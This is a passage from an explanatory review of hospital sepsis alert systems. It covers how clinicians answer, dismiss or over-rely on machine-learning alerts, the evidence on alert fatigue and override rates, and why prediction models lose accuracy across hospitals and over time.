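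Some of those dismissals may have been correct at the time. Providers responding to a TREWS alert judged whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, and a patient who didn't could have developed it hours later. The confirmations may also look more accurate than they were, because the sepsis label depends partly on whether certain orders were placed, and providers who confirm an alert are more likely to place them.

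Sepsis was as uncommon among unanswered alerts as among dismissed ones. Perhaps some providers who didn't enter a judgement had still looked at the patient and seen nothing worrying.

Henry and colleagues attribute the high response partly to the alert's accuracy. They point out that providers confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated, while the original Epic model had a precision of 2.4% at Michigan. But the 38% reflects providers' opinions about each patient, and the 2.4% is the share of individual alerts followed by sepsis within 24 hours. When each study's researchers counted each encounter once and used their own sepsis labels, the PPV was 25% for TREWS and 12% for the Epic model. TREWS had the higher PPV even though sepsis was rarer in its hospitals, but the two studies defined sepsis differently.

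The study measured the last step, a change in care, as the time from the alert to the first order for antibiotics. The median time was 1.85 hours shorter when a provider confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, after adjustment for differences between the patients, providers and shifts. However, a provider who confirms an alert already believes that the patient has sepsis, and might have ordered antibiotics just as quickly without the alert. The adjustment can't account for this because the record doesn't contain what the provider suspected beforehand.

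Two of the researchers, Katharine Henry and Suchi Saria, also have a commercial interest in the result. They and Johns Hopkins are entitled to revenue from Bayesian Health, which Saria founded and which has a licence agreement with the university.

### Which alerts go unanswered, and which true ones providers dismiss

To find out what makes a timely evaluation more likely, Henry and colleagues studied 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. Providers evaluated 80% of these alerts within three hours. To study dismissals, the researchers used the 2,463 of these patients who had a timely evaluation and a long course of antibiotics, usually at least four days. The long course makes it more likely that the patient really had a serious infection. Providers dismissed 712 of these alerts, or 29%.

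The table gives adjusted risk ratios. A ratio of 1.22 means that the outcome was 22% more likely when the factor was present.

| Factor | Evaluated within three hours | Dismissed although the patient had sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Provider works in the emergency department | 1.22 | 0.47 |
| Provider evaluated another alert in the past 30 days | 1.22 | 0.66 |
| Many alerts in the unit in the past 24 hours | 0.94 | no clear difference |
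| Patient over 70 | 1.06 | 0.69 |
| Typical signs of sepsis missing | no clear difference | 1.28 |
| High general severity of illness | no clear difference | 1.46 |
| Alert between 3 p.m. and 11 p.m. | no clear difference | 1.20 |
| Alert between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. | no clear difference | 1.19 |

Whether a provider answered an alert depended mostly on the provider and hardly at all on the patient. This makes sense because the alert was an icon, which the provider had to open before learning much about why it appeared. Providers were slightly less likely to answer as the number of recent alerts rose, which is consistent with alert fatigue.

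Once providers had opened the alert, their response depended heavily on the patient's condition. "Typical signs missing" means that the patient had at most one of three findings: high lactate, an abnormal white cell count, and an abnormal temperature. Providers were more likely to dismiss alerts for these patients, although a warning could add the most to what providers already know in these cases. This result is less certain than the others because the ratio was 1.01 before adjustment and rose to 1.28 only after the researchers adjusted for the other factors.

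Providers dismissed alerts more often when patients were severely ill. Such patients often have another condition that explains the abnormal results. For example, a doctor treating a heart attack may attribute low blood pressure to the heart rather than to sepsis. Providers dismissed fewer alerts on patients over 70, perhaps because they worried more about missing sepsis in older patients.

The figures for evening and night shifts should be read with caution because the adjusted ratio for the day shift is also above 1, at 1.12. The three shifts cover the whole day, so the ratios cannot all be above 1 if each compares one shift with the other two. The unadjusted ratios were 0.87 for the day, 1.04 for the evening and 1.15 for the night. These support a higher rate of dismissal at night, but not clearly in the evening. Henry and colleagues suggest that busy staff may find it faster to dismiss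 an alert than to confirm it and complete the paperwork.

The benefit of recent experience also has two possible explanations. Using the tool may teach providers to trust it, or providers who like such tools may use them more often. Only the first explanation would mean that a hospital could raise its response rate by getting reluctant staff to practise with the tool.

All patients in the dismissal analysis received antibiotics within a day of the alert, so their treatment was late at worst. The analysis leaves out patients with sepsis who received no antibiotics in that time. Dismissing the alert could have harmed these patients most, and the ratios may not apply to them.

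### Nurses and providers

Ginestra and colleagues studied Early Warning System 2.0, a machine-learning model for severe sepsis and septic shock, at a teaching hospital in Philadelphia. For six weeks in November and December 2016, five months after the alert's introduction, they surveyed a nurse and a provider about each of 362 alerts on patients outside intensive care. The first survey came within six hours of the alert.

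| | Nurses | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Replied to the first survey | 180 (50%) | 107 (30%) |
| Found something new after responding | 24% | 13% |
| Thought that the patient had sepsis | 13% | 40% |
| Did not change their view of the patient's risk | 55% | 62% |
| Reported that the alert changed management | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

Providers were three times as likely as nurses to think the patient had sepsis but less than a third as likely to report a change in management. The most likely explanation is that they had already suspected sepsis and acted before the alert fired, in which case an alert can be correct without having any effect.

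The figures for suspected sepsis are uncertain, however. *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, a conference abstract with interim results from the same survey, gives 38% for nurses and 67% for providers. The nurses' figure would be about 50 out of 132, while the final paper's 13% is about 23 out of 180. The count can't have fallen as more replies came in, so the two reports must use different ways of counting the answers. In both, providers suspected sepsis much more often than nurses did.

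Non-response limits the other results too. If none of the staff who did not respond changed their management, the alert changed management for 15% of the nurses and 3% of the providers surveyed. Staff who had just found an alert useful may also have been more likely to respond.

Nurses and providers probably understood "changed management" differently. A nurse can decide to check a patient more often, and staff who liked the alert mentioned closer monitoring and better team communication. Providers may have counted only new tests or drugs. An earlier survey, which Elaine Chen summarised for Relias Media, found that management changed for about half of the patients with alerts. The most common changes included closer monitoring, basic tests, fluids and antibiotics. Nurses viewed that alert more favourably than providers did, as in Philadelphia, but fewer than half of either group found it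 helpful.

Providers' opinions of an alert may improve with hindsight. In the interim results, 13% of providers surveyed within six hours found the alert helpful, compared with 33% of those surveyed after two days, when the course of the illness was clearer. Only 30 providers answered the later survey, so the increase could easily be due to who replied.

Boussina and colleagues sent the San Diego alert to nurses because nurses open patients' charts often. An emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once and would see a pop-up only after opening the right chart. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month, and the pattern of their replies changed little over the five-month study.

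This arrangement gives the nurse's judgement a lot of influence over what the doctor hears. Among patients with sepsis, those whose nurse replied to the alert by promising to notify the doctor received antibiotics sooner. For an 80-year-old man with typical values for the other factors, the researchers' model predicts antibiotics 7.7 hours after triage if the nurse chose that reply and 14.5 hours after triage if the nurse chose "No Infection Suspected".

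The phone call should not get all the credit for the difference. Patients whose nurse replied that treatment or tests were already in progress received antibiotics almost as early as those whose nurse promised to notify the doctor; the modelled gap was less than an hour. The replies may mainly reflect how easy each patient's infection was to recognise.

### Emergency departments and wards

Emergency providers at Johns Hopkins were more likely than ward providers to evaluate an alert, and less than half as likely to dismiss a true alert. Henry and colleagues offer several reasons. Emergency staff use the record system more steadily through a shift, so they are more likely to see an alert icon. Most first alerts occur in their department, which gives them more practice with the tool. They also know less about each patient, and US hospitals already expect them to follow a set protocol for sepsis.

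A ward doctor may have known the patient for days, which gives her more grounds for overruling an alert. She can recognise a fast pulse as normal for this person or as the expected result of yesterday's operation. That knowledge can prevent unnecessary treatment, but it can also lead her to explain away an early sign of sepsis. The study can't show which happened more often, because it reports dismissals by department only for patients who had sepsis. If emergency providers were more likely to confirm any alert, they would have dismissed fewer true alerts but also accepted more false ones.

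Emergency doctors can be positive about alerts that prompt a specific action. *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* describes a system that paged the attending doctor about blood cultures, antibiotics or lactate tests for patients with possible sepsis. During a 35-day pilot, it sent 371 pages, fewer than one per doctor's shift. In 61 of 70 survey replies, doctors rated the pages as helpful or better. One doctor credited a page with revealing that nobody had ordered blood cultures.

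That is 87%, compared with 16% of the Philadelphia providers. But the two systems differed in more than the department. The Philadelphia alert warned of a risk that many providers already knew about, while the pages concerned specific treatment steps, which a doctor could carry out at once. The 70 replies may also have come from the doctors who liked the system most.

### When staff follow an alert they should question

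A clinician can also make a mistake by doing what an alert seems to require. *AI enters the exam room*, a Scientific American article (Schellmann, 2026), describes a case from St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. The nurse in charge told another nurse, Adam Hart, to take the woman to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

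Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys could not remove extra fluid well, so he warned that a large infusion could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The account comes from Hart. The hospital declined to discuss a specific case but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it. The article doesn't say whether the woman had sepsis, so the alert itself may have been right. Hart saw the danger in the treatment that the protocol attached to it. A model can correctly estimate a patient's risk of sepsis without accounting for whether the usual treatment is safe for that patient.

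The treatment protocol that Boussina and colleagues tracked in San Diego calls for giving patients with septic shock or low blood pressure 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours, which is 1.8 litres for a 60 kg person. Henry and colleagues suspected that providers might dismiss true alerts to avoid this requirement in patients with chronic kidney disease, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They found only a slight increase in dismissals (a ratio of 1.08), which could be due to chance. The study didn't report whether providers confirmed the alert and adjusted the fluids or followed the protocol.

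Hart's story shows how pressure to follow an alert can arise without anyone acting in bad faith. The alert made the case seem urgent, the protocol specified a treatment, and a senior colleague ordered it. The nurse with the best view of the patient then had to disobey to use his own judgement. Hart did not give in, and one story can't show how often staff do.

A hospital can also require staff to respond to every alert while leaving treatment decisions to them. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Schellmann that by his estimate about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, but hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one. He said this took nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to the care teams.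 Under a policy like this, a response rate near 100% would show that staff were following the rule, whether or not they trusted the alerts.

*Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of research on staff views, found that nurses and acute care doctors saw machine-learning models as a partner in diagnosis and the final decision as their own. Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026), in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, similarly recommend that an alert lead to a fresh assessment and closer observation, and warn against letting it trigger antimicrobial drugs automatically.

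Researchers know much less about over-reliance than about dismissals. At Johns Hopkins, providers confirmed 5,256 alerts on patients who did not meet the study's criteria for sepsis, a quarter of the evaluated alerts on such patients. Some providers may have deferred to the alert against their own evidence, while others may have suspected sepsis independently and been wrong, or been right about a patient the criteria missed. Henry and colleagues did not measure unnecessary antibiotics, and Boussina and colleagues did not examine what happened to patients without sepsis. To count cases of over-reliance, a study would have to record what clinicians thought before they saw the alert, or hide the alert for a random group of patients and compare how many in each group received unnecessary antibiotics.

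## Do clinicians respond less when alerts are frequent?

Clinicians accept a smaller share of alerts when they receive more of them, especially when the same alert repeats for the same patient. The clearest evidence comes from reminders about routine care in general practice. The evidence for sepsis alerts is weaker, and much of it is staff complaints. A falling acceptance rate doesn't prove alert fatigue, because clinicians should accept a smaller share of alerts when more of them are false.

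### Overload and desensitisation

Alert fatigue could arise through overload, when staff receive more alerts than they have time to handle. A nurse who gets four alerts in ten minutes can't check all four patients properly, however accurate the alerts are. It could also arise through desensitisation, when staff learn from repeated false alarms that checking is rarely worth the effort. A nurse who checked ten alerts last week and found nothing will expect little from the eleventh, even if she has time to check it.

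If overload is the cause, clinicians' response should fall when alerts arrive together or patients are complicated, and recover on quiet shifts. If desensitisation is the cause, their response should start high when a hospital introduces an alert, fall as false alarms add up, and stay low even on quiet shifts.

Overload and desensitisation also have different remedies. Sending fewer messages or giving staff more time would relieve overload. To reverse desensitisation, a hospital would have to make the alert more accurate, or at least change how it looks so that staff notice it again.

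### A test in New York health centres

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and accepted about one in five. They also received 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies, and accepted fewer than 1%. The reminders are the better test because the acceptance rate for drug warnings could hardly fall further.

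The researchers split the clinicians at the median of each measure and compared the share of reminders that each half accepted.

| Measure | Clinicians below the median | Clinicians above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% |
| Number of illnesses per patient | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Visits per year | 20.6% | 21.8% |

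About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning that the clinician had already received the same reminder for the same patient that year. After adjustment for the other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% lower rate. The number of visits per year was not associated with acceptance.

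Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders to see whether clinicians became desensitised to them. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a reminder to vaccinate patients over 65 against flu, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by later in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

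Ancker and colleagues conclude that their results fit overload and do not support desensitisation, but the evidence against desensitisation is weak. Six reminders are a small sample, and the clinicians were already receiving thousands of similar messages a year, so they may have been desensitised before the new ones appeared. The researchers also counted the effect of repeats as overload, because each repeat takes time to review. But clinicians may equally have learned that repeats seldom contain anything new, which is desensitisation as defined above.

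The acceptance rate may be lower because clinicians have time for only a limited number of extra tasks per visit, not because they paid less attention. If so, they would do little more in response to additional reminders. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.60 per visit. If she gets four and her acceptance rate is 30% lower, at 14%, she acts on 0.56.

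Other studies that Ancker and colleagues cite have mixed results. In one, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which is consistent with desensitisation. In a randomised trial of public health messages, each additional message per week cut the odds that recipients remembered the content by 41%. But a study of drug alerts found no link between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode. Both mechanisms probably play a role, and how much they do probably depends on the kind of message.

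### What happens in experiments with false alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, ran a laboratory experiment to measure the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop answering an alarm that has often been false. They interrupted 138 students during a demanding coordination task with alarms modelled on those in aircraft cockpits. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time.

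About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so followed an all-or-none strategy.

Probability matching works badly for a clinician who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 of 100 alarms are true and she answers 25 at random, she will catch only about six of the true ones. The original Epic sepsis alert at Michigan had a PPV of 12%, so staff who responded to it this way would miss 88% of the true alerts.

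Hospital staff can check the record and examine the patient, so they don't have to choose at random. They also have more to lose than a student if they ignore a true alarm. At Johns Hopkins, providers evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts although only 25% were for patients with sepsis, so they were not responding in proportion to the alerts' accuracy.

People can also respond too much to a poor alarm. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) reports an experiment in which students classified what they saw on a display resembling the controls of a production plant, with help from a warning indicator. For some students, the warnings carried no useful information. These students partly adjusted but kept responding to the warnings until the end. They found the warnings hardest to ignore when the display combined them with the information they were judging. A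 false sepsis alert might likewise be harder to discount if it appears among the patient's vital signs, although the experiment did not involve patients.

Meyer's results suggested a distinction between two kinds of trust, compliance and reliance, which he developed in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alarm sounds and reliance as the tendency to hold back while it is silent. A nurse complies when she checks a patient because of an alert, and relies on the system when she skips a check because no alert has fired.

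Staff should act on alerts more readily when the PPV (the share of alerts that are correct) is higher, and the absence of an alert should reassure them more when fewer patients without one have the condition. At Michigan, 5.4% of hospitalisations without an alert involved sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all hospitalisations, so the absence of an alert was little reason to relax. Alert logs can't show whether staff relaxed anyway, because the software doesn't record when a nurse decides not to check on a patient.

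In experiments reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while missed events lowered only reliance. If hospital staff behave the same way, frequent false alerts would make them slower to act on an alert and less likely to be reassured by its absence.

### Where "49% to 96%" comes from

Papers on alert fatigue often state that clinicians override or ignore between 49% and 96% of alerts. Sperber, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) quote this range in *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support*, a study of early-warning scores at Duke. The range comes from a 2006 review of drug-safety alerts, reprinted in van der Sijs's doctoral thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009).

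Van der Sijs and colleagues searched the literature from 1980 to 2004 and found 17 relevant publications, nine of which reported how often doctors overrode alerts. The alerts appeared while a doctor was entering a prescription and warned of problems such as drug interactions, allergies, overdoses and duplicate orders.

The 49% comes from warnings about definite drug allergies at a Boston teaching hospital, where the override rate varied between 49% and 73% over five years. The 96% comes from medium-severity interaction warnings in Boston primary care. Some results in the review fall below this range. Doctors at one hospital overrode only 27% of serious overdose warnings, which the reviewers noted as an exception. In a Montreal study, doctors overrode 35% of interaction warnings, but the reviewers suspected that the rate was low because the study had put some interactions in a separate category.

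Override rates for drug alerts can be high. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 7,098 interaction alerts for inpatients, and doctors overrode 92% of them.

These rates don't apply directly to sepsis alerts. A drug alert interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a treatment, and she overrides it by going ahead with the order. The alert usually follows a general rule about two drugs, and that rule may not matter for a patient who has taken both for years. A sepsis alert concerns the patient's current condition and calls for an assessment, often when no order is pending.

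"Override" also has no fixed meaning for a sepsis alert. At Johns Hopkins, providers left 11% of TREWS alerts unanswered, but the figure rises to 66% if dismissed alerts are included. Nurses in San Diego replied to nearly all their sepsis pop-ups, while Sperber and colleagues report that frontline nurses at Duke ignored 86% of alerts based on NEWS. A hospital has to define what counts as a response before it can measure its own override rate.

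### What trainees at Penn State reported

In March 2022, Hijjawi and Ssentongo invited all 673 residents and fellows at Penn State to take a survey about the hospital's sepsis pop-up, and 92 replied (13.7%). Of the 80 who recognised the alert, 50 (62.5%) reported that excessive alerting caused alert fatigue, and 62 (77.5%) found the alert unhelpful.

The researchers asked the 67 trainees who found the alert or its companion treatment tool unhelpful to give their reasons:

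- 75% reported that the alert fired for patients who did not have sepsis
- 69% reported that it fired for patients already receiving treatment for sepsis
- 67% reported that it fired too often
- 51% objected that it appeared when they opened the chart, which was the wrong moment in their work

Trainees annoyed by the alert had more reason to answer the survey than those who hardly noticed it. The 50 who reported fatigue were 7% of all 673 trainees. The true share could be almost anywhere between that and 94%, which is what it would be if every trainee who did not reply was also fatigued. The sample also included 17 trainees in paediatrics, who rarely saw the alert because it fires only for adults.

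The survey recorded what trainees thought of the alert, but it had no data from the record system on what they did when it fired. Their opinions may not reflect how they responded. Some hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* felt less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A doctor who ignores every alert might therefore report less fatigue than one who checks each alert.

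Other research does describe changes in how staff respond to alarms. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have signalled deterioration, and some switched them off or avoided them.

### Why an override rate doesn't measure fatigue

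Ignoring a false alert is often the right decision because it saves time and can spare the patient unnecessary treatment. In one study that van der Sijs reviewed, experts agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override a valid drug alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers who overrode drug interaction alerts most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure, so a high override rate can include both sensible and dangerous decisions.

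A hypothetical example shows why the two should be counted separately. Three wards each have 25 patients with sepsis who trigger an alert, and the software also sends false alerts.

| | Ward A | Ward B | Ward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| False alerts | 75 | 175 | 75 |
| True alerts that staff act on | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| False alerts that staff act on | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Override rate | 65% | 80% | 65% |
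| Share of true alerts that staff act on | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Ward B has the highest override rate because more of its alerts are false. Its staff act on as many true alerts as staff on Ward A do. Ward C has the same override rate as Ward A, but its staff miss three times as many true alerts.

Counting responses per alert can also mislead, because the rate can fall even when staff respond just as often for each patient. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* compared an advisory in a health record before and after a redesign. The advisory fired an average of 1.12 times per patient before the redesign and 4.92 times after, but staff clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods. Clicks per firing therefore fell from about 60% to 14%.

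Researchers could measure alert fatigue directly by tracking how often the same clinicians act on true alerts as the alert burden changes. Reviewers who don't know how staff responded would first decide which alerts were true. The researchers would then count timely assessments and treatment as well as clicks.

Researchers would also need to vary the number of alerts at random, for example by switching off repeat alerts on a randomly chosen half of the wards. Without randomization, wards with many alerts may also have sicker patients and busier staff, who would respond more slowly under any system. To separate the two mechanisms, researchers could check whether clinicians' response recovers on quiet shifts, as it should if overload is the cause.

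The TREWS study came closer to answering this question than an override rate does, because it related providers' responses to the number of recent alerts in their unit. Providers responded slightly less after many alerts, but the number of alerts was not randomized, so the difference could reflect how busy the units were.

### Raising the threshold or retiring alerts

A higher threshold reduces the number of alerts but misses more cases, as the results for the Epic Deterioration Index showed. Researchers calculated that trade-off from patient records, so it doesn't show whether staff would respond better to the remaining alerts.

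Studies of drug alerts suggest that reducing alerts may improve response only modestly. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts. More serious warnings don't always get more attention. In van der Sijs's review, doctors at one hospital overrode 27% of serious overdose warnings and 53% of less serious ones, but primary care doctors in Boston overrode 89% of the most serious interaction warnings and 85% of the least serious.

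Van der Sijs asked doctors and hospital pharmacists about 24 drug interaction alerts that doctors often overrode, and found that few could safely be switched off for the whole hospital. A surgeon may learn something from an alert that is useless to a kidney specialist.

### Stopping alerts once treatment has begun

An alert takes up a doctor's time and adds little when the doctor is already treating the patient for sepsis. About a third of the Penn State trainees who criticised the tools asked for an option to reply that the patient was already being treated. Doctors could already silence the alert in other ways, but 36 of the 80 trainees who recognised it did not know how.

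Withholding alerts for patients on antibiotics can make the alerts look less accurate. The original Epic model flagged 843 patients with sepsis at Michigan, and 660 of them received timely antibiotics anyway. Withholding those 660 alerts would have cut the total number of alerts by 9% but lowered the PPV from 12% to 3%, because all 660 were true alerts. Also withholding alerts for patients without sepsis who were on antibiotics would offset part of that drop and reduce the burden further. A hospital that judged this change by PPV alone might reject it even though it reduced work for staff.

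Suppression also has to fit the way staff work. At the Michigan children's intensive care unit described in *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, the alert kept returning until the bedside nurse completed a second screening form. Routine respiratory therapy also set off about 15% of the alerts, which the hospital could address by changing the alert's criteria.

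### Lock-out periods

A lock-out blocks repeat alerts for a fixed time after each alert. This is attractive because clinicians who override an alert once usually override its repeats. In the New York results, they overrode 88% of repeat reminders for the same patient that year and 99.9% of repeat drug warnings. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found that the odds of accepting an interaction warning were 97% lower if the patient had taken the drug before. A doctor who knows that a patient tolerates a drug learns little from another warning about it.

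Repeated sepsis alerts are different because the patient's condition changes. A doctor who rightly dismissed an alert at noon may need another at 6 p.m. In the Tufts simulation, silencing alerts for eight hours probably blocked useful warnings.

A shorter lock-out reduces this risk but blocks fewer repeat alerts. *Prediction of hypotension events with physiologic vital sign signatures* used a 15-minute lock-out with a model that predicts low blood pressure in intensive care. The length should depend on how fast the condition develops and how soon staff can reassess the patient.

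A hospital can instead cap the number of messages. The emergency department paging system in *Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* followed patients only after an emergency provider had confirmed their sepsis alert, and it sent at most two pages per patient. Doctors rated the pages highly, but the pilot had no comparison group without these limits, so it can't show how much the limits contributed to those ratings.

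### Routing alerts to a central team

A central team can reduce overload for bedside staff by checking alerts first, if the team has time for the work and passes on only some of the alerts. The Kaiser policy that Elven Mitchell described doesn't reduce overload this way, because bedside staff must evaluate every alert.

Filtering also loses some true cases. If a team judged TREWS alerts exactly as the Johns Hopkins providers did and passed on only those it confirmed, bedside staff would receive a third of the alerts, and the PPV would rise from 25% to 51%. But the team would withhold a third of the alerts about patients who had sepsis. A remote team might do worse because it can't examine the patient. Its members would also see all the false alerts, so they could become desensitised even if they were not overloaded.

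### Replacing pop-ups with a passive display

Among the Penn State trainees who criticised the tools, 40% chose an alert that didn't interrupt them, making it the most popular suggestion. For *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*, Lazzarino, Borek and colleagues interviewed 22 nurses and senior doctors at three hospital organisations in England and watched staff at work in two of them. Participants also wanted less intrusive alerts, as well as more accurate ones.

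Some participants also saw value in an alert that demands attention. One nurse thought it helped junior staff ask for help because they could not ignore it. Participants found alerts less useful for staff experienced with sepsis and in units with more senior doctors per patient. A hospital could therefore reserve interruptive alerts for junior staff on general wards and give experienced staff a passive display, although the study did not test this.

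In the small Mayo Clinic trial, Dziadzko and colleagues found that the difference in acknowledgement time between pager and screen alerts could easily be due to chance, and they ended the trial early. The two groups also reported similar fatigue, but the researchers measured general tiredness, not alert fatigue.

Nurses at Duke University Hospital told researchers that the NEWS alert kept firing for the same patient after they had declined it, and that they did not know how to use the score. The hospital then replaced it with a machine-learning model that sorts patients into red, yellow and green groups. The new alert goes mainly to charge nurses, who oversee the other nurses on a ward, and it fires only around the shift changes at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m.

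A smaller hospital in the same health system kept NEWS, and Sperber and colleagues are comparing how staff at the two hospitals adopted their scores. Because the scores differ in their inputs, timing, users and display, a better response at the larger hospital would not show which change had helped. Alerting only twice a day can also delay care. A patient who starts to deteriorate at 9 a.m. could wait eleven hours for the next alert.

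## Why does a model do worse in another hospital or another year?

A prediction model does worse when a hospital's patients or records differ from those its developers used. At nine hospitals in one American network, the AUROC of the original Epic Sepsis Model ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. But some models stay accurate at new sites, as Duke's Sepsis Watch did when it ranked patients in four emergency departments in Ohio. Patients and records can also change within one hospital, sometimes in a few weeks, so a good test result can go out of date.

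### Four ways in which patients or records can differ

Population shift is a difference between the patients a model was built on and those it is used on. The model works only from records, so a change in how staff measure or record patients can have the same effect as a change in the patients themselves. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes the main kinds of shift in terms of X, the signs in the record, and Y, the outcome (here, sepsis).

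A new hospital may have different patients from those the model was built on. Suppose developers fit a sepsis model mostly to younger adults, and a hospital with many patients over 80 starts using it. The mix of signs, P(X), changes. If a patient with given signs has the same risk in both places, P(Y|X) stays the same and the model's formula may still be right for each patient. However, the hospital will get more alerts, and the developers had few older patients to fit the formula to.

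Sepsis may also be more or less common. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a review of 34 studies, found sepsis rates between 0.15% and 50%. Where sepsis is rarer, the PPV falls and the predicted risks become too high. If 8% of patients had sepsis at the developers' hospital and only 2% do at the new one, a predicted risk of 40% should be about 14%, even if sepsis looks the same in both places.

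The same signs can be more strongly linked to sepsis in some patients than in others. A temperature of 38.2°C and a pulse of 104 suggest infection in someone who has just walked into an emergency department, but they mean less in the 72-year-old man two days after his bowel operation. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared these links across nine services in a single hospital. In the emergency department, 95% of the recorded variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 38% in intensive care. In some services, white cell count, creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) did not distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it. Only lactate distinguished them in all nine. Statistical significance also depends on the number of patients,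 so smaller services may account for part of the difference.

Finally, hospitals measure and record patients differently. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, give the example of a hospital whose protocol requires a fixed set of tests whenever doctors suspect infection. A model fitted to its records can give high scores to patients who had those tests, whatever the results. At a hospital that runs the same tests on everyone, the model would give nearly every patient a high score.

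A model's measured performance can also change because the definition of sepsis changed. When researchers moved from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3, some patients gained or lost the label without any change in their health. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that the AUROC, PPV and lead time of a single locally trained model varied substantially with the definition. Two hospitals that report different accuracy for the same model may therefore have similar patients but define sepsis differently.

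### Why the remedy depends on the cause

Butler and colleagues describe a fictional hospital that adopts a sepsis model from elsewhere and finds its predictions inaccurate. The staff notice that the vital signs in their records differ from those in the developers' records. They try importance weighting, which refits the model while counting some of the original patients more heavily, so that the group resembles the new hospital's patients. This barely helps, because the difference comes from the two hospitals' monitors, which give different readings for the same person, and not from the patients.

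In a hypothetical example, if the new monitors read blood pressure 8 mm Hg too low, a patient with a true pressure of 100 is recorded as having 92. Importance weighting would give more influence to the original patients with readings near 92. But those patients really had a pressure near 92 and were sicker, so the refitted model would still overestimate the new patient's risk. Adding 8 to every new reading fixes the problem without changing the model.

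Weighting can be the right remedy when a model does worse for a different reason. Butler and colleagues also discuss a model that predicts whether patients with heart failure will return to hospital. The developers' hospital admits only severe cases. A patient with severe asthma may be admitted because of the asthma, while a patient without it needs worse heart failure to be admitted. Asthma therefore seems to protect the heart in these records, but this false link weakens or disappears at a hospital that admits patients more freely. Developers can correct it by weighting each patient by the inverse of their chance of admission, but they need data on people who were turned away to calculate that chance.

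| What differs at the new hospital | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|
| More patients of a kind rare in the original records | Weight the original records, or add records of such patients |
| Sepsis is rarer or more common | Rescale the predicted risks and reset the threshold |
| A sign has a different link to sepsis | Refit the model on local records, or leave the sign out |
| Equipment gives different readings | Correct the readings |

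Butler and colleagues expect most healthcare settings to have several kinds of shift at once, and they acknowledge that diagrams of cause and effect are often incomplete or wrong. Their framework is a way to reason about the problem. Their sepsis case is invented, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a real hospital would recover.

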